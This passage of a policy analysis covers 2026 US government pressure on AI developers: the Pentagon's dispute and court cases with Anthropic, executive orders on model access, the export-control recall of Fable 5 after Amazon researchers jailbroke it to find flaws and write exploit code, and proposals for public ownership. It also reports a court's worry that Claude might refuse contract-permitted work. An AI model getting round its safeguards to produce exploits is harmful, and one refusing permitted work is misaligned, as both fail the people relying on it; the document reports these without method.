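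A company that defies a valid order risks criminal penalties, so Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and asked a court to intervene within days. The threat could also work without an order. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, notes that the availability of a power is sometimes enough leverage. Other AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, which left Anthropic isolated, but the leverage failed in this case. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to the threat, and Warren said Congress hadn't passed the Act as a tool "to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

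Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026, so an order after that date would depend on a further extension.

### What a supply chain designation does

A supply chain designation keeps a supplier's products out of government systems. Congress created this power mainly to guard against foreign spies or saboteurs tampering with equipment the government buys. Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts.

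| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Effect on Anthropic | No part in contracts for the Pentagon's national security systems | The Pentagon removes its products, and contractors can't use them in Pentagon work |
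| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Early ruling | 26 March: the court blocks the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: the court refuses to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Later status | Judgment still in effect in late September | Request for a rehearing filed on 13 October |

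In California, Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that openly insisting on contract terms isn't sabotage. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The memo warned that Claude could contain backdoors, but the government later stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could access models already in use. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

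Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, which answers much of the best argument against the ruling. Thayer (2026) makes that argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He says the decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason not to buy Claude, but a much weaker reason to tell defence contractors not to use it in work unrelated to the military.

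The appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the broader law. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse work the contract allowed.

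The evidence for this fear was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and partly on a claim that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. But Lin found that the researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The appeals court deferred to the government much more than Lin did, asking only whether its decision was reasonable and reading unclear parts of the law in the government's favour.

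The strongest objection to the ruling comes from Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as saying the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Almost every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading the Pentagon could probably find a "risk" in any of these developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says in its petition for a rehearing that this gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

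The ruling also creates a problem for the proposal in *AI-Enabled Coups* to train government AI systems to refuse illegal orders. Training them this way might give officials a reason to exclude the developer, at least if they disagreed with it about what was illegal.

The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to one, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, there was no public sign that the court had decided.

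A designation takes away only a company's customers, so it isn't appropriation, but it can make refusal very expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A company facing that loss might give the government the control it wants without being ordered to.

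### What Apple's dispute with the FBI showed

US law sometimes requires companies to give the government technical help. For example, a 1994 law makes telephone companies build networks that police can lawfully wiretap. Where no specific law applies, the government has tried using the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work.

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California used the All Writs Act to order Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone that one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting had used for work. His employer, the county, owned the phone and had agreed to the search. Apple would have had to write software that disabled the phone's limits on guessing its passcode. The company fought the order, arguing that no court could make it build a tool to defeat its own security. The FBI dropped the case in March, after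 someone else showed it a way into the phone.

No appeals court ruled on the question. In a separate New York case, another magistrate judge refused a similar request because the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer" (quoted by Rozenshtein). His reason is the strongest objection to using the All Writs Act this way. The Act helps courts carry out powers they already have, and doesn't give the government a general right to make companies write software.

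Anthropic would find it harder to use that objection against the Defense Production Act, because Congress wrote that Act specifically to compel production. Apple's case is more useful as a sign of how judges might react to an order to build something that works against a company's own product. It also shows that the government can try to compel help without special warning, since the FBI knew what it wanted from Apple once it had a locked iPhone.

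### What officials knew about Claude

Nothing in Lin's account suggests that a safety report led to the Pentagon's demands. The federal reporting rule had ended in January 2025. California's law had been in force for less than two months when Hegseth met Amodei, and reports under it go to state officials. Anthropic did cooperate with voluntary federal testing, and classified exchanges might not appear in a court record, so a report could have played some part. But the Pentagon didn't need one. Hegseth knew about Claude's "exquisite capabilities" because his department had paid for it, checked it for security and used it for about two years.

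The first premise of the argument therefore fails in this case, because notice would have given the state little new information. The second premise holds up better, since officials who knew Claude well responded by asking for fewer limits on its use, as those who expect appropriation would predict. But these officials worked for a military department that wanted to use the model, and regulators with the same information might have reacted differently.

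If the government can compel a developer's cooperation without early notice of its models, the developer can't protect itself by keeping quiet. The military learns what a model can do by buying it, or from its public release if the developer avoids military work. Abolishing notification duties would leave the Pentagon about as well informed as before, while public safety officials would know less. Anyone worried about a takeover would do better to limit the government's power to compel companies, for instance by having Congress specify whether the Defense Production Act can override a supplier's safety restrictions.

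The dispute is weaker evidence about a model that no customer has seen. Anthropic's Mythos was such a model until April 2026, and the company briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving anyone outside Anthropic access to it. It announced the model on 7 April. Around the middle of the month, according to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA and NASA began deploying it. The government began using Mythos soon after being told about it, but with Anthropic's agreement, though an export-control order of 12 June restricted the public version of a later Mythos model. Even without the briefings, the agencies might have asked for Mythos once it was announced, so the briefings may only have saved them time.

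### How a report could still strengthen an order

A critic of notification duties could accept all of this and still argue that a report makes compulsion easier to justify. Title I requires the president to judge that an order is necessary or appropriate for national defence. To control a material's distribution in the civilian market, he must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption.

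Hegseth weakened any such finding when he told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". If a company instead reported that its unreleased model could break into networks that no other model could, the government could use the report as evidence that the model has no substitute. The government would also have a better answer to a judge who suspected that national security was a pretext. Lin was suspicious partly because the Pentagon's file contained so little evidence, and a series of warnings from the company would have added much more.

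A brief in the Washington case shows how this might work. In *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, Foretek (2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier AI poses to the world.

The reply has some merit, but two facts weaken it. AI companies already make alarming statements in public, so the government often has this kind of evidence without a report. The legal standard is also loose, since a president who only has to "deem" an order necessary can usually find some reason, and the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's reasoning on fairly weak evidence. A report would make the most legal difference when a single company has a dangerous capability that it hasn't disclosed to anyone, which is unfortunately also when a warning would be most useful for safety.

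It also matters who receives the reports. Michael negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote in a memo that it was a security threat, although the Pentagon's rules assigned that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. In October 2026, according to Hoefer, the White House task force chose him to work out how AI companies should report incidents. There is no evidence that he would misuse the reports. But his department wants to use the companies' models and has already acted against a company that refused its terms, so a developer that finds something alarming might well hesitate to report it.

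## April to August 2026: From early access for testing to government control over releases

The Pentagon dispute, over a model the government had already bought, was followed by disputes over models that most customers hadn't yet used. In April 2026, US officials were testing such models by agreement with the developers. By the end of June, they had forced one off the market and persuaded another company to hold back its newest release.

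Some of this was restraint, some was appropriation, and some is better described as leverage. Officials use leverage when they exercise a power, or threaten to, in order to win concessions that the power doesn't cover.

### Mythos Preview and testing by agreement

Anthropic warned officials about Claude Mythos Preview in early briefings, and some agencies soon got access to the model with the company's consent. Anthropic limited all other access to Project Glasswing, a group of partners who use the model to secure important software, and no one else restricted the release.

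Anthropic also had some influence on the rules that followed. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company spent the ten weeks to the end of June working with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and national security agencies as they developed the approach in Executive Order 14409.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in May that the government didn't need coercive powers, because the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tested models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had taken part in the testing since 2024, and many other leading developers had just joined them. The institute worried that a power to vet models would let officials delay a model's release until its developer made political concessions.

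### The executive order of 2 June

Much of Executive Order 14409 is about defence against hackers. The Federal Register text gives agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Agencies must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Supporters of notification duties hope governments will use early warning in this way.

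The order's part on new models lets a developer voluntarily ask officials whether a model under development counts as "covered", give them access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with them to select the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency before designating a model as covered. Government access must come with rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property, use and disclosure. These topics cover most of what companies had worried about under the 2023 reporting rule, but the order leaves the rules themselves to a later framework.

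The 30-day limit offers only partial protection against delayed releases, because the order doesn't limit how long trusted partners can remain a model's only users. If a developer gives officials a model on 1 September, it can pass the model to those partners by 1 October. Officials can then ask for a longer delay before wider release, and they will already have helped decide who the partners are.

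The ban on licensing is also narrow. Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Officials can't cite section 3 as their authority for requiring a licence, but they can still use their powers under other laws. Just Security, a law and policy website, pointed out that the order invoked no statute that could support mandatory permits. It predicted that courts would quickly block any permits imposed without one. The Commerce Department found a statute to use ten days after Trump signed the order.

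Taking part has other risks for a company. The Congressional Research Service notes that a large store of sensitive model details in federal systems could attract hackers, and that participants may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results.

### Memorandum 11

Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June, told the national security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff and set them deadlines. They have 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that their staff no longer have weaker models than the public does.

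The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, including subcontractors. They can make exceptions for up to a year, but must report each one to the White House.

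Claude already worked roughly this way on the Pentagon's systems. The memorandum extends the arrangement to every supplier. A company keeps ownership of its model and the income from it, but after delivering the model, it has no practical way to refuse a particular use. This is a mild form of appropriation by contract. A company can avoid it by not selling to these agencies, although few would want a dispute like Anthropic's.

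There is a good reason for the rule. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the government depends on a technology it didn't design and cannot replicate. If a dispute over contract terms causes a system to fail during an operation, the people relying on it are in danger whichever side is right.

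The memorandum also puts some limits on the state. The agencies may not use AI to censor free speech or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and commanders are responsible for compliance. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the references to civil liberties as lip service. The limits also depend on what is lawful, a standard Amodei had rejected as too weak in February.

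Government policy is to buy AI from companies, but agencies may build their own where security or mission needs make a commercial product unsuitable.

Nothing in the memorandum depends on a developer's report. Its main connection with the executive order is the NSA director, who also helps lead new security partnerships with willing developers. Small Wars Journal (2026) compares these partnerships to an existing NSA arrangement involving Anthropic engineers, in which cleared specialists help evaluate and harden commercial models. The executive order's limits on "use" might keep officials from turning a test into operational use, but people who have tested a very useful model will know what to ask for in the next contract.

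### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. A small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, and the general public got Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards against use for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had spent the weeks before launch testing those safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations. Some officials in Washington must therefore have known that the release was coming.

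Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards, and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

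At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, and that it required Anthropic to get a licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere. The term covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement applied to a customer in Paris and to an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa.

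US citizens inside the United States could legally have kept using the models. But the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company shut off both models for everyone within hours.

### Disagreement over the danger

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's reasons as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, and he accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. According to a separate report based on a single source, officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised that issue with it.

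Anthropic replied that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the national security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It thought new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

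Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two approaches that help explain the disagreement. The first is to judge a model by what it adds to the tools an adversary already has. The second is to treat a dangerous capability as enough reason for control, even if rival models have it too. Anthropic was arguing from the first. Hoefer also takes the second seriously, because a government can't take back a capability that has spread, and it may be too late to act once there is proof that a model offers something new. The second approach is also easier for officials to apply, since they don't need to know what every other model can do. But nearly every frontier model has some capability that officials could call sensitive.

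Anthropic's later tests mostly supported its position. Three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and much smaller model. Anthropic had a stake in the results, but the models were publicly available, so others could check them. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. It counts slightly against the company that on 12 June it mentioned only the identification of minor flaws, and did not describe the exploit code until its account of 30 June.

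The evidence for a recall was weak, judged by what Fable 5 added. A government that knew only that Amazon had broken the safeguards on a version of Mythos could reasonably have wanted a pause of a few days while experts checked, but the controls on Fable lasted 18 days.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually to specific buyers. No earlier letter had been nearly as broad, and Rozenshtein says the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

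Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. That regulation is a strange basis for cutting off a hospital in Canada, for example, and Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

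Export law covers technology as well as goods. It treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The legal question is therefore what, if anything, Anthropic releases when someone uses Fable.

The weights are the clearest case, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on the weights alone would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them, and Rozenshtein warns that those employees could include researchers needed to fix the problem.

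The government could instead try to control the model's answers. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for a cyberattack, so an answer containing working attack code might count. This avoids the argument about release, since users do receive the answers. But Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than a kind of answer. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Fable's filters let dangerous answers through, which the two sides disputed.

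The broadest possibility is that access to the running model is an export. Commerce's past statements make this hard to defend. It has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under export law, which it would have had little need to do if existing law clearly covered such access.

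Commerce's best reply is probably that access looks more like a transfer of the technology if users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reverse-engineering ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes programs in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can work back from them to the human-readable source code. If that possibility isn't enough to create an export, the possibility of distillation may not be either.

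A Biden-era rule would have given the government a clearer tool by putting model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

Rozenshtein, who wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, found the legal authority plausible. The later Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain, which is the better assessment because the essay examines the cited provisions more closely. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule.

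The legal doubts made little practical difference in June. When Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act in February, Anthropic had three days to refuse in public. The export letter took effect on arrival, and Anthropic obeyed it the same evening. An export control is more limited, though, because it can stop a company from supplying a model but can't make it supply one. The order of 12 June therefore only restricted supply, at least at first.

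### How Anthropic got its models back

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide it to organisations on an attached list, or to foreign employees of those organisations or of Anthropic. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that about 100 organisations regained access. Reddie says the list included government agencies.

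Anthropic had decided who could use Mythos in April, but the government now decided, using its own list. After Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. Officials therefore kept some influence over who got access after their legal controls had ended.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Access returned on 1 July. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He was using the language of licensing, which an order had disclaimed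 less than a month earlier.

Anthropic announced several commitments along with the news:

- earlier and wider government access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers;
- prompt notice to officials of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- advance copies of its reports on threats, and participation in the new clearinghouse;
- dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

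Some of this continued earlier work, and it isn't clear which commitments officials demanded, if any. But a company doesn't need to lend the government computing power to fix one jailbreak. If Anthropic offered the computing power to get Fable back sooner, or to avoid another letter, then a temporary restraint gave the government leverage to get lasting benefits that it couldn't have gotten through export law.

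The order was prompted by information from a third party, not by a disclosure Anthropic was required to make. Anthropic had already let officials test Fable's safeguards, and they had let the launch go ahead. This sequence fits the earlier argument that a surprised government reacts more strongly than an informed one. Anthropic's openness may still have contributed to the order, because the briefings on Mythos had taught officials why a break in Fable's safeguards could be serious. They would probably have learned that anyway from the public announcement in April.

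### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's case is closer to what critics of early notice have in mind. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities before launch. The government asked OpenAI to start with a small group of trusted partners, and it did so on 26 June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning to open the model to everyone.

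Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the choice of partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as vetted by the government. OpenAI says only that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean that officials approved each name or only that they received a list.

OpenAI concluded from its own tests that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. The model was OpenAI's strongest for cybersecurity, and on one benchmark it performed about as well as Mythos Preview while producing a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, however, it found bugs and some components of an attack but didn't assemble a complete, working one. OpenAI judged the model better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and objected that the delay kept a useful tool from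 the people who defend computer networks.

On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI had given the government early notice, and the government responded by controlling the release. But the control was short, and there is no sign that officials took the model or made OpenAI change it. There is also no public evidence that anyone used the 12 days to patch anything.

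If OpenAI had said nothing, officials would have discovered the model's abilities on launch day, when they could still have sent an export letter. Staying silent might have saved OpenAI 12 days, or it might have led to a recall. Telling officials early doesn't guarantee gentler treatment, because Anthropic had also worked with them before launching Fable 5.

### The unpublished framework

Agencies had until 1 August to design the executive order's voluntary framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was finished and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but didn't describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on 13 October that the government still hadn't published it. He couldn't tell which models it covered, who had access to the document,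 or whether developers in the programme could still share models with foreign governments. Any restriction on sharing could affect the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5.

Officials may have good reason to keep the test itself secret, because a published benchmark for hacking ability might help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. Officials could still explain the review procedure without giving attackers anything useful, including how long a review may last, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it.

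The table compares these episodes. The judgements in the last column are about what happened and don't imply that officials intended it.

| Episode | Who informed officials | Power used | What the state gained | How long it lasted | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | None | A warning, then use by some agencies | Use continued after April | Use by consent; Anthropic restrained itself |
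| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Developers that take part | A presidential order that binds agencies only | Up to 30 days' access and a say in choosing partners | No end date | Mostly restraint, with an opening to appropriation |
| Memorandum 11, 5 June | Suppliers, in the course of sales | Contract terms | Models that suppliers can't switch off | No end date; yearly review of agency guidance | Mild appropriation |
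| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Amazon | Export-control letter | A recall; later, early access, information and computing power | 18 days, or 14 for some users of Mythos; commitments have no stated end | Restraint, then probably leverage |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | OpenAI | A request | A delay, and knowledge of who had the model | 12 days until reported approval | Restraint, probably with some leverage behind it |
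| Framework, August | Developers that take part | Unpublished | Unpublished | Finished by 3 August; still secret in mid-October | Too little public information to judge |

### How a voluntary system can work as licensing

The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. He writes that the administration sets the standards for new models, decides who gets them early and determines when the public can have them. The Foundation for American Innovation has quite different politics, but its *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the executive order a "de facto involuntary" system of pre-approval.

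Conner sees the controls on Fable as an implicit threat to every other developer. As a made-up example, suppose a two-week delay costs a company $50 million and a recall costs $1 billion. A company that cares only about money should accept the delay if it thinks refusing adds more than a 5% chance of a recall. After June, a 5% chance wouldn't have seemed high. The government could therefore get every developer to comply after sending only one letter, and each company could truthfully say it had agreed to the delay.

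The evidence fits this fairly well. If Sacks is right, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw its model and then received an order. Two weeks later OpenAI received a request and accepted. OpenAI gave another reason for cooperating, which was that it was the quickest way to broad availability while the government worked out a repeatable process. But that would only be true if the government could slow the launch down.

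Conner argues that an informal system also lets officials punish companies they dislike. He gives two hypothetical examples of what the government could do under secret rules. It could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. It could also delay one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

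The treatment of Anthropic gives some grounds for the worry. The Pentagon was already trying to exclude the company as a supply chain risk. Hegseth celebrated the export order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, the controls ended in less than three weeks, and officials soon held back a model from OpenAI, which had no such dispute with them. Still, Anthropic lost products that customers were already using, while OpenAI only postponed a launch. Retaliation may have made officials quicker to act against Anthropic, but it doesn't explain the whole policy.

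Other critics are more concerned that controls will hurt US companies or won't work. RANE, a risk intelligence firm, warns that limits on release could slow US innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical goods to track. That seems too strong for a model that runs on a company's own servers, since Anthropic switched Fable off in an evening. The objection applies better to models with published weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

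### The case for public control of dangerous releases

If a jailbreak really had made Fable usable as a weapon, a voluntary system with no enforcement power would have depended on Anthropic's willingness to withdraw a popular product. According to Sacks, the company had already refused to do so. Reddie points out that developers know more than governments about their models, but their commercial incentives don't always match the public interest. Developers are deciding on risks that fall mostly on other people, such as patients at a hospital attacked by hackers.

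Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents a case that the order was the export system working as designed. On this view, officials who suspect that a jailbreak is giving foreign users dangerous capabilities should stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. Temporarily withdrawing a harmless model is expensive, but a few days' delay in withdrawing a dangerous one could be much worse.

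Anthropic accepts much of this. Days before the order, Amodei wrote that the government should have the power to block or deter a model's release if third-party assessment found that it posed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. While complying with the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process, and on 30 June it asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. A power to block releases after outside assessment amounts to mandatory testing, at least for the most capable models. OpenAI asked for less in June. It wanted a repeatable process for future releases and didn't want this kind of government access to become the default.

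Established companies can benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet, so their support doesn't prove that such rules are wise. But Anthropic took this position both before and after the government used a similar power against it, which makes the position harder to dismiss as public relations.

Conner also thinks the executive branch may sometimes need to stop a model, and says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Such a power would suit the Fable case better than the prior court approval in Anthropic's draft bill, because even a fast hearing may come too late if a jailbreak is already spreading. With it, Commerce could have suspended Fable on the Friday evening and shown Amazon's report to a judge the following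 week. Anthropic could have replied that Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the same exploit, and the government would have had to explain why only Fable needed to be withdrawn.

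## March to December 2026: Proposals to nationalize AI companies or take shares in them

The release controls of summer 2026 left Anthropic and OpenAI privately owned. During the same months, a senator, several writers and President Trump floated plans to give the public partial or full ownership of the leading AI companies. The idea also had some support inside the industry. In March, Futurism quoted Sam Altman as saying it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he didn't think that was very likely.

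These plans help test the fear that early notice leads to a takeover. If capability reports make people want the state to own AI companies, advocates of state ownership should be talking about capabilities. Officials might keep quiet about a confidential report that influenced them, but senators and columnists have to give their reasons in public.

### Half of every large AI company

The largest plan came from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. The summary of his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time tax of 50 percent of a company's equity, paid in stock. The tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, so it would probably reach chip and cloud companies as well as model developers. The Treasury would collect the shares 90 days after the bill became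 law and put them in a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund).

Companies that also run other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work within the same 90 days. That deadline looks very short for a company like Google, whose AI models are built into most of its products.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a list that Congress supplies, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. One seat would go to an expert in AI safety. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution but would need at least one other shareholder to pass one.

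In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders also wanted the government to have equal representation on each company's board. Board seats would matter more than shareholder votes, because directors can ask to see internal test results and object to a release. The government would then learn about dangerous capabilities as an owner, without any reporting law. This would reverse the order in the takeover argument, in which telling the government early leads to state ownership.

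Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 percent a year, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for each American. His main argument is that companies built their models from books, songs, code and conversations that millions of people produced, so the public should share the proceeds, much as Alaskans share their state's oil revenue. He also says AI threatens jobs, privacy and mental health, and that Americans must be able to slow it down. In the op-ed, he mentions a "very real fear" that AI smarter than humans could act independently, with catastrophic results, but he doesn't cite a test result, an incident or a particular model to support this.

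The bill would require anyone who buys more than $25 million of AI products or services to report it to the tax authorities, so that sellers can't evade the tax. This reporting duty has nothing to do with AI capabilities.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won majorities in the November elections, which may improve its chances of a hearing, but the president could still veto it. Analysts interviewed by The Center Square said the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and push AI work overseas. To discourage companies from leaving, the bill would tax those that move abroad if their management stays in the United States or most of their shareholders stay the same. Those rules might keep existing companies from leaving, but they wouldn't stop founders from starting new ones abroad.

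### Five percent of OpenAI

In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI itself had discussed a smaller stake, giving the US government 5 percent of the company. That would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). Altman wanted every leading US developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's. The government would pay no cash and would hold the shares through a public wealth fund (The Next Web, *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn*, 2026). A source told Axios that the talks were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

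News of the offer came days after the government had delayed GPT-5.6 Sol, but the delay can't have been the original reason for it. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* had already reported in June that Altman first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025 and had raised it with officials from time to time since. The delay may still have made the offer more urgent.

A 5 percent stake in one company would share little wealth. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, OpenAI's contribution would give each American about $6 annually. Stakes of 5 percent in every company the Sanders bill covers would raise that to only about $100.

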